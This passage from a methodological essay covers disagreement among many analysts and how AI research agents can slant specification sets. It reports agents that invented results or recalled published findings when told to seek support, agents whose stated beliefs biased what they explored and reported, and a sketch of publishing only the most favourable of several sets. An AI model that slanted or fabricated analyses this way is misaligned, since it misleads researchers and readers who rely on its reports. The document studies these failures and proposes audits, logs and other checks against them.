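The analysts also rated one another's work twice. In the first round, they read other teams' methods without the results and rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that each method suited the question. The median odds ratio was 1.31 for analyses that never scored below 4 and 1.28 for the rest. In the second round, two or three analysts who knew a team's technique judged whether its final analysis had dealt with seven possible problems, such as excluding many cases unnecessarily. They were more convinced by analyses with fewer unresolved problems, but both scores were almost uncorrelated with the size of the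 estimate (0.06 and −0.03).

The second round is only weak evidence that quality didn't matter. If flaws make some estimates too high and others too low, the errors cancel out in this kind of correlation. Each score is also an average across an analysis's reviewers, which hides whether they agreed.

A dispute over two control variables is more revealing. The data recorded each player's club and league at the time of collection, but he could have received his red cards years earlier at other clubs. One team leader found that controlling for club and league might explain why some teams found no significant effect. The organisers asked the ten teams that had used these controls to rerun their models without them, and let each team decide whether to change its final analysis. About a quarter of the 29 final analyses still controlled for the league's country, and four controlled for the club.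 These analysts knew the data, had heard the objection and could see how the controls changed their own estimates, but they still made different choices.

### How far the spread shrank when the question was fixed

In a 2021 reanalysis, Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl argued that the teams had answered different questions. From the teams' reports, they identified four:

- whether darker-skinned players receive more red cards, which requires no controls
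- whether referees are biased, which requires controls for other reasons a player might be sent off, such as his position
- which factors best predict red cards, with skin tone as one candidate
- what an unorthodox method might turn up

They chose the question about bias and built a set of specifications for it. They excluded the number of goals a player had scored, because a player who is sent off has less time to score. They also left out the referee's identity and country, and used only logistic regression. These choices removed the analyses aimed at prediction or exploration, but the set still contained a specification with no controls, which answers the first question. Five decisions with three options each and one with two gave 486 specifications.

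The table compares this set with the teams' results. The second row is calculated from the 29 published estimates, and a dash means there is no published figure.

| Analyses | Number | Median odds ratio | Standard deviation | Share significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All teams | 29 | 1.31 | 0.45 | 69% |
| Without the two largest estimates | 27 | 1.31 | 0.18 | 70% |
| Teams that clearly asked about bias | 10 | 1.33 | 0.10 | – |
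| Auspurg and Brüderl's set | 486 | 1.28 | 0.06 | 68% |

Rohrer and colleagues cite this reanalysis in favour of a shared estimand, but the table supports a more modest claim than theirs. About two-thirds of the fall from 0.45 to 0.06 comes from dropping two estimates whose confidence intervals reached 11 and 79, and a reader could have discounted those for imprecision without settling the question. The fall from 0.18 to 0.10 is better evidence, though it rests on only ten teams. The last step, to 0.06, partly reflects how one pair of researchers built their grid. Many of its specifications differ only in whether age, height or weight enters the regression as a straight line or a curve, and such similar specifications tend to give similar estimates.

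The share of significant results hardly changed after Auspurg and Brüderl fixed the question, so someone who judged the claim by that share would have found the results about as divided as before.

Across the 486 specifications, the choice to control for the club changed the estimate most, lowering the odds ratio by about 0.12 on average. The club could be a mediator, because some clubs may teach a more aggressive style, or a collider, because top clubs may select players who avoid red cards. Auspurg and Brüderl weren't sure which it was, and they kept the control as an option. The original teams had disagreed about this control, among others, and clarifying the question didn't settle the disagreement because it is about what causes what.

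Some evidence suggests that judges agree. Auspurg and Brüderl report that Cristobal Young and a co-author independently built a set of specifications from the same data, with many more forms of model, and got a very similar distribution of estimates. Of the original analysts, 78% agreed that the association was positive and its cause unknown. Auspurg and Brüderl went further and thought that unmeasured factors, such as the exact minutes each player spent on the field, probably explained it.

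### Immigration and support for welfare

The red-card analysts' beliefs before they saw the data had little relation to their estimates (a correlation of 0.14), although a sample of 29 teams can't rule out a moderate correlation. In 2022, Nate Breznau and colleagues reported a larger experiment on a more political question, in which 73 teams used the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Miao and colleagues later took their human results from this experiment.

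Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, analysed 71 of the teams, which had fitted 1,253 regressions. All the teams had started by reproducing the same published finding of no effect. Most of their own estimates were also close to zero, but some were strongly negative and others strongly positive. According to the 2022 paper, "no two teams arrived at the same set of numerical results".

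Before the analysis, the organisers asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau classified 31 teams as pro-immigration, nine as anti-immigration and the rest as moderate. Among the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9% were significantly negative and 3.7% significantly positive, compared with 2.8% and 5.9% for the pro-immigration teams. After adjusting for the teams' disciplines, experience and size, Borjas and Breznau found a gap between these two groups equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates.

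Five decisions accounted for between half and two-thirds of the gap:

- whether to combine attitudes to different programmes into one score
- whether to count the immigrants already in a country or the new arrivals
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to add the 2016 survey to the earlier ones

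Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations of decisions with the lowest average estimates, and only pro-immigration teams used those with the highest. But all of these decisions except the multilevel model arguably change the quantity a team is estimating. Much of the gap might have disappeared if the organisers had specified which immigrants, programmes, countries and years they meant.

Four or five other participants had rated each design without knowing which team had produced it or what the team had found. These reviewers tended to prefer the moderate teams' designs, which averaged 0.35 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.03 for the anti-immigration teams and −0.33 for the pro-immigration teams. Borjas and Breznau suggest that the reviewers may have been rewarding conventional designs, which tended to confirm the finding of no effect that everyone had just reproduced, and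 note that an unconventional design could be closer to the truth. A panel of these reviewers would probably have narrowed the range of results, but it might have excluded good analyses as well as bad ones.

Researchers also disagree about whether ideology affected the results. The 2022 paper concluded that researchers' characteristics didn't explain them. Breznau, who led that study, and Borjas now argue that its main regression controlled for the teams' modelling choices, which are how the teams' views would affect the estimates. Controlling for those choices is a mistake when the target is the total effect of ideology. Borjas and Breznau found a link with ideology in 88% of the 883 versions of their own analysis, using the lenient threshold of p < 0.10.

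Auspurg and Brüderl responded with *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (2026). They reproduced the published numbers but argued that a coding error had excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. When they corrected it, the link was no longer significant. They also objected that Borjas and Breznau had used a different outcome variable and weighting scheme from the earlier paper. In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau concluded that the comment offered no new evidence that justified a correction.

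Four specialists working from the same data therefore disagree about which observations belong in the analysis, what the outcome variable should be and how to weight it. Running all 883 specifications can't settle the dispute over observations if they all share the contested coding. Borjas and Breznau themselves warned that the experiment wasn't designed to test for ideology and had too few anti-immigration teams. A link between researchers' views and their choices is plausible, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

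### Three reviewers for each analysis

Many-analysts studies show which analysis each team prefers, but a team may also consider other specifications reasonable. Miao and colleagues measured acceptance more directly by having three reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field rate each of 40 analyses. AI agents had written the analyses, ten on each of four questions: immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. The reviewers did not know that AI agents had written them. They saw a summary of each analysis's outcome, exposure, sample, controls, model and standard errors, about as much as a typical paper reports.

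The reviewers judged whether each analysis contained a major methodological error, serious enough that nobody should trust the estimate as an answer to the research question. At least two of the three reviewers found no such error in 31 of the 40 analyses. On average, a reviewer found no major error in 69% of the analyses.

To measure how well the reviewers agreed, Miao and colleagues had to allow for luck, because two people who pass most analyses will often give the same verdict by chance. Agreement statistics correct for this:

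(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The best-known version, Cohen's kappa, estimates chance agreement by assuming each reviewer votes at random, at their usual pass rate. When almost everything passes, this estimate is very high, so kappa can be low even if the reviewers agree on nearly every analysis. Miao and colleagues therefore used Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this problem. For pass-or-fail votes, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average pass rate.

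Agreement between reviewers was low, with an average AC1 of 0.30 across pairs. With a pass rate of 69%, chance agreement under AC1 is 2 × 0.69 × 0.31, or 43%, so a score of 0.30 means that two reviewers gave the same verdict about 60% of the time. Under kappa, chance agreement would be 57% and the score even lower, at about 0.06.

The majority verdict also doesn't by itself show that the reviewers shared a standard. If three reviewers had each passed 69% of the analyses at random, about 31 of the 40 would have received a majority, the same number that Miao and colleagues found. The reviewers weren't necessarily guessing, since each may have applied a careful but different standard.

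With agreement this low, two reviewers like these would each admit about 28 of the 40 analyses, but only about 20 would be admitted by both. The voting rule matters even more, since the published figures imply that about 14 analyses would get in if all three reviewers had to approve, 31 if two had to, and about 38 if one was enough.

An AI reviewer didn't resolve the disagreement. It matched the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, fewer than the 31 it would have matched by passing every analysis.

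Forty analyses are a small sample, and the reviewers couldn't examine the data or discuss their verdicts. The questions were also broad. Whether coffee affects health, for example, depends on the health outcome, so a reviewer might have rejected a competent analysis because it measured a different outcome from the one they had in mind.

### Which machine-learning algorithm?

Some choices are hard to judge even when the quantity being estimated is clear. Linde and colleagues reanalysed a study that used machine learning and could not decide whether the algorithms were interchangeable (a Type E decision) or some were better than others (Type N).

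In many such studies, an algorithm turns raw material such as text into a variable for a regression. The available algorithms are all supposed to measure the same thing, so restating the research question doesn't help the researcher choose between them.

Ranking algorithms by accuracy may not help much either. Linde and colleagues point out that researchers usually check how well an algorithm sorts cases into categories, but often overlook whether the probabilities it assigns are accurate. One algorithm could do better than another on the first test and worse on the second. An algorithm's mistakes are also seldom random. If it misclassifies articles from one country more often than those from another, the errors can bias a comparison of the two countries, so an algorithm that makes more mistakes but spreads them evenly might be the better choice. Even with simple methods, the choice can change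 the result. Linde and colleagues cite a study that identified 37 dictionaries for scoring the sentiment of news articles and showed that switching between them could reverse the direction of a finding.

### Vague questions or lasting disagreement

Both explanations of the disagreement seem partly right, but they apply to different decisions. Stating the estimand can settle which outcome, population or kind of effect an analysis should address, and it probably removed some of the variation between the red-card teams, but it can't settle what role a player's club has in causing red cards or which algorithm measures a variable best. Gao and Xiao's AI models likewise agreed mainly where econometrics has a textbook answer. Miao and colleagues found that AI agents told to hold opposing views still reported different results when they all had to estimate the same quantity.

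None of these studies tests the two explanations against each other. A study could do so by randomly assigning reviewers of the same analyses to see either the broad question or a precise estimand. If agreement were much higher among reviewers given the estimand, most of the disagreement would have been about the question. If agreement stayed near 0.30, the set of reasonable specifications would depend on who reviewed it even when the question was carefully worded.

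Anyone who uses a panel could publish the number of votes for each option along with the final set. Readers could then recalculate the share of specifications that support the conclusion under a stricter or looser cutoff, and see whether the conclusion depends on the cutoff the panel used.

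## How a research agent can shape a conclusion by choosing the set

If qualified reviewers can't agree on which specifications are reasonable, whoever chooses the set has a lot of freedom, and a research agent can use that freedom in minutes. Even if the agent invents no data and every specification in its set could pass peer review, the share that supports the conclusion could still depend mostly on which specifications the agent chose to include.

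### Five places where a set can lean

A slanted set tilts the overall result for reasons unrelated to the quality of the specifications. The slant can enter in at least five places:

- The wording of the question. "Does the training programme raise pay?" admits both hourly wages and annual earnings, while "does it raise hourly wages?" admits only one of them.
- The options listed. Readers can judge the options in a grid, but they may not notice one that never reached the list, such as the trend control that one model left out for Gao and Xiao's Paper I.
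- The options excluded as invalid. The published effect in Paper E came entirely from comparisons with units that had already received the treatment, a known source of bias. The agents rejected such comparisons, and 78% of the estimates in their grid had the opposite sign. That exclusion was justified, but an agent could defend an unjustified one in the same technical language.
- The decisions held at a default. In Paper A, 58% of the distinct specifications with the published outcome definition supported the claim, against 2% of those with an alternative definition. The agents' grid included both and gave 30%. If the agents had held this decision at one option, they would have reported either 58% or 2%.
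- Near-copies. Gao and Xiao told the rating agent to merge redundant options, but at least three of the ten grids still contained specifications with identical estimates. Paper A's 216 specifications gave only 191 distinct ones. These duplicates did little harm, but nobody had picked them to favour a result.

Small choices in several of these places can add up. Suppose an evaluation of a training programme has two measures of pay and two samples, with ten specifications for each combination. The table uses invented numbers to show how many of each ten support the claim that the programme raises pay.

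| | Workers of all ages | Workers under 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly wages | 9 | 6 |
| Annual earnings | 4 | 1 |

In the full grid, 20 of 40 specifications support the claim. One agent adds a version of hourly wages with the highest values capped, uses only the all-ages sample, and excludes annual earnings because they mix pay with hours worked. Another adds a capped version of annual earnings, uses only the sample of workers under 30, and excludes hourly wages because they leave out people without a job. If each capped measure gives the same results as the original, the share of specifications that support the claim changes as follows.

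| Step | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 20 of 40 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Add a near-copy | 35 of 60 (58%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |
| Hold the sample fixed | 22 of 30 (73%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| Exclude one measure | 18 of 20 (90%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

A referee might accept either agent's reasons, and both agents could truthfully report every specification in their final set.

The simplest way to get a particular answer deliberately is to have an agent build several sets of specifications, then publish the one that best supports that answer. A set can also favor one conclusion unintentionally, because the instructions mention a belief or because the model habitually uses certain methods. Researchers have studied both cases, but mostly by recording the single analysis each agent reports, so the evidence about whole sets is less direct.

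### Agents that differed only in a stated belief

Miao and colleagues gave pairs of agents opposite beliefs about the same question. On immigration and coffee, the two beliefs differed on the direction of the effect. On social media and gut bacteria, one agent believed in an effect and the other doubted it. Each agent's instructions stated its belief in a short paragraph based on a real position in the literature. All the instructions ended with the same request to analyse the data rigorously, and no agent was told to reach a particular result.

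Each agent worked through ten rounds, fitting ten specifications in each. It could see all its earlier results when it chose the next ten, and at the end it picked one of its 100 specifications to report. With 20 agents for each belief on each of the four questions, the agents produced 160 reports. An AI reviewer from a different company passed 137 of them (86%), with similar pass rates for the two beliefs. Miao and colleagues based their results on these 137.

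Opposing beliefs led to different findings on all four questions. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare programmes, and agents with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report that it lowers support. On average, the two groups' estimates of the effect of a one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population differed by 2.0 percentage points. The gap among human teams that had analysed the same survey was 2.8 percentage points, so the agents' gap was about 72% as large.

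The 72% is a rough comparison. Miao and colleagues labelled a human team anti-immigration if it had strongly believed the hypothesis before starting, which isn't quite the same as opposing immigration. Auspurg and Brüderl also dispute whether ideology affected the human results at all. That dispute doesn't affect the gap between the agents, because the experimenters assigned the agents' beliefs.

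Miao and colleagues compared z-statistics, which divide each estimate by its standard error. The gap between the two sides was 5.7 for the agents and 0.6 for the human teams. A reader who saw one agent report from each side would often have seen two confident and opposite findings.

The experiment pushed agents toward a view harder than a user does by mentioning her opinion once. The shared instructions told every agent to recall its perspective at the start of each round, and the immigration prompts told both sides to trust their own judgement about which findings were most credible. The instructions also required each agent to search widely and then choose one result, the procedure most likely to turn a belief into a biased report.

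### How the gap grew

In the first round, agents assigned opposite beliefs got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap then widened steadily as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next. It widened again when each agent chose a specification to report, because that specification was, on average, closer to the agent's assigned belief than its specifications from the tenth round. Exploration and final selection both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

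In a multiverse analysis, the agent reports everything it ran, which removes the final selection, but its exploration still decides what is in the set. Miao and colleagues logged every specification, so they could see what each side had explored. Compared with anti-immigration agents, pro-immigration agents had 2.2 times the odds of measuring new arrivals, which tended to give positive results, and 0.62 times the odds of measuring the immigrants already in a country, which tended to give negative results. Across all the options, the more pro-immigration agents used an option relative to anti-immigration agents, the more positive its results tended to be, with a correlation of 0.72.

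If one of these agents had published its 100 specifications as a multiverse analysis, the options that suited its belief would have had extra weight. This might have changed the share supported only modestly, because the two sides' specification curves overlapped substantially. Miao and colleagues don't report the share separately for each side.

The agents' written reasoning shows how this can happen without an obvious error. Two agents with opposite beliefs ran nearly the same simple regression and got the same small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. Only the pro-immigration agent, which had reason to dislike the result, treated it as a reason to check further. It suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimates and decided to control for country and survey year, a reasonable step.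 In the experiment as a whole, controlling for country made a positive result less likely, so this wasn't an obvious way to get the answer it favoured.

Miao and colleagues then repeated the immigration experiment with three changes:

- They shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare. The two sides still disagreed, with a gap of 0.008.
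- They fixed the estimand in advance. Every agent had to estimate the effect of the immigrant share on one combined score for welfare support, and a gap remained.
- They replaced Anthropic's Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, and the gap appeared on both the real and the shuffled data.

On the shuffled data, the agents could reach opposite conclusions even though there was nothing to find. The gap was only 40% as large as on the real data, which probably gave them more ways to disagree, such as two measures of immigration that pointed in different directions. The second change matters most for the estimand condition, which fixed the outcome and the immigration measure but still let the agents choose the sample, model and controls.

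### Agents told to look for support

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, compared a wider range of instructions on three datasets: the red-card data, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a long-running survey of American voters. They fixed the hypothesis and estimand for each dataset, then ran four AI models under five personas, ranging from an analyst who doubted the hypothesis to one strongly encouraged to find support for it.

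A separate AI auditor read the full transcript of each run, including the code and its output. The auditor was necessary because, in trial runs, some agents had invented results and others had recalled published findings from their training instead of analysing the data. Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed the audit.

The share of runs that judged the hypothesis supported differed between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking personas by 34 percentage points on the voter survey and 66 on the programming trial. Most of this gap came from the two personas instructed to seek confirmation. A persona that merely expected the hypothesis to be true gave results fairly close to those of one that expected it to be false. Miao and colleagues cite this study and one other as evidence that explicit prompting can lead AI agents to inflate their estimates.

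The audit rejected 53% and 57% of the runs from the two confirmation-seeking personas, compared with 21% to 23% for the other three, which narrowed the gap in support but didn't close it. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models under test. It rejected 18% of its own runs and between 26% and 48% of the other models' runs. Sonnet's runs may have been better, but Bertran and colleagues had no second auditor to rule out favouritism.

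The two studies seem to disagree about whether a stated belief is enough to change the results. The difference may come from how much the agents searched. Miao's agents had to fit 100 specifications and review their results before every new round, and the two sides hardly differed in round one. Bertran's agents decided for themselves how much to explore. If this explanation is right, a stated belief does little harm when an agent commits to an analysis early, and more when the agent keeps seeing results and choosing what to try next. Neither study tested this explanation by changing only the amount of search.

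### When nobody intends a slant

In their pilot study, Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude agents without personas ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an American share index. Each agent tested the same six hypotheses about how the market had changed, for example in trading volume, volatility and the cost of trading. The agents worked in isolation because, in trial runs without isolation, some had found and copied others' work.

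All 150 agents measured change by fitting a trend line to the data. In the human finance project that the pilot imitated, 58% of teams had instead used a method based on relative changes. Gao and Xiao suggest that their instructions may be partly responsible, because they asked for the average change per year and a test against no change, which suits a trend line. If so, the wording of the question helped remove the most common human approach from the set, although nobody had judged it invalid.

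The agents' choices also depended on which model they ran. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used autocorrelation, which measures how well one price change predicts the next. All agents running Claude Opus 4.6 used variance ratios, which compare price movements over longer and shorter periods. The two models' estimates differed significantly on all six hypotheses.

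Trading volume shows how much such a habit can matter. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6% a year. All 150 estimates were statistically significant. Sixty of the Claude agents counted shares, as did 34 of the 35 OpenAI agents that Gao and Xiao ran as a comparison. A set drawn up by the OpenAI agents would therefore have contained almost only share counts, and a reader could have mistaken the agents' near-unanimity for robustness.

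Running more agents doesn't correct this, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. Most of a hundred Sonnet agents made the same choice on market efficiency, so they don't represent a hundred independent opinions. Gao and Xiao suggest that a group drawn from several models would be more varied. However, models from different companies can leave out the same methods, and all 35 OpenAI agents followed the same instructions, which may have discouraged the relative-change method.

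This kind of slant need not favour anyone's hypothesis, so in a single paper it is less worrying than deliberate slanting. It could do more damage across a field, because if many researchers rely on the same model, their sets will share the same omissions and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

### Checks on each kind of slant

Most of the proposed checks rely on four ideas: fixing the set before anyone sees an estimate, having a separate judge rule on the options, logging each exclusion with its reason, and letting readers change the set. The table applies these ideas to the five places where bias can enter a set.

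| Where the set can lean | Check | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | State the estimand and publish the agent's instructions | A gap remained with the estimand fixed; no test of publishing instructions |
| Options listed | Pool lists from several models before estimating anything | Two models' lists differed on ten papers; no comparison with a list by experts |
| Options excluded | Use a separate judge and log every exclusion with its reason | Judges catch errors but disagree on close calls; no test of whether logs reduce slant |
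| Decisions held at a default | Fix the grid before estimating, then let readers change the defaults | Indirect support for fixing the grid first; no test with readers |
| Near-copies | Merge similar options and report the number of distinct estimates | Exact duplicates still got into at least three of ten grids |

The best evidence for fixing the set in advance comes from the first round of Miao's experiment, when the agents hadn't seen any results and the two sides barely differed. Gao and Xiao apply the rule strictly in their finance study. An agent fixes the grid in advance, and the agents that prepare the data are forbidden to test for any link between treatment and outcome. Gao and Xiao didn't run the system without these rules, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

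Fixing the set in advance has the same weakness as preregistration when the author already knows the data. An agent may have learned the published results of a well-known dataset during training, as some of Bertran's agents apparently had. Fixing the set also doesn't remove biases that don't depend on knowing the results, such as a model's preference for one measure.

A separate judge is good at finding errors. Gao and Xiao's reviewing agents found code that didn't do what its label claimed, and Bertran's auditor removed many of the runs in which the agent had searched for support. But a judge who examines specifications one at a time can't tell whether the set as a whole favors one conclusion. Miao's reviewer passed both sides equally often because the individual analyses were mostly sound. To detect a slant, the judge would need the whole list, including the options that the agent rejected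 or held fixed.

Having agents review one another may not help either. In Gao and Xiao's pilot, 42% of the agents changed a measure after written AI feedback, but the spread of the estimates hardly changed. The agents then read the five highest-rated reports, and many copied the methods in them. Among agents measuring trading volume, 87% of those using dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those using shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao attribute this to imitation, since there was no analytical reason to swap.

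Logs make it possible to measure a slant in an agent's choices. Miao and colleagues could calculate the correlation of 0.72 only because they had a record of all the specifications. They also trained a program to predict, from a specification's choices alone, whether its estimate would be positive. It scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor with a complete log could use the same approach to check whether an agent had favoured the options that led to one answer. If the log also gives reasons for exclusions, a critic can dispute a reason, restore the option and rerun the grid. Gao and Xiao did this for the finance papers, and the average share supported changed little.

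Precise instructions leave an agent fewer choices that could slant the result. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented specification of one human team from the red-card study and let them deviate where they saw a good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's, so the choices that the team hadn't documented made little difference. This was one specification from one study, and others may leave more choices open. Bertran and colleagues also want researchers to publish their exact prompts, as they would publish code and data. Readers could then spot an instruction to look for supporting evidence, but not the model's own tendencies.

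Letting readers change the set is the least tested of the four ideas. In the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who saw several analyses moved towards the median result, which was sensible because experts had checked the options. If the set were slanted, readers could move towards a slanted median. Participants rarely came up with alternatives themselves, so readers would probably seldom use a button for adding options unless someone else had supplied a list. Showing nine analyses instead of three helped little more, so a short list might be enough.

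None of these experiments tests the checks on complete sets. Researchers could do so by giving agents with opposite beliefs the same paper and having each build a full grid, first without checks and then with one check at a time. Comparing the gap between the agents in the share supported, with and without each check, would show how much slant that check removes.

Even then, someone could have an agent build five sets and publish only the most convenient one, with its grid fixed in advance, a separate judge's rulings and a complete log of that run. The other four would leave no trace unless the company that provides the agent, or a public registry, kept a record of them. At under $100 per paper, running all five would cost less than $500.
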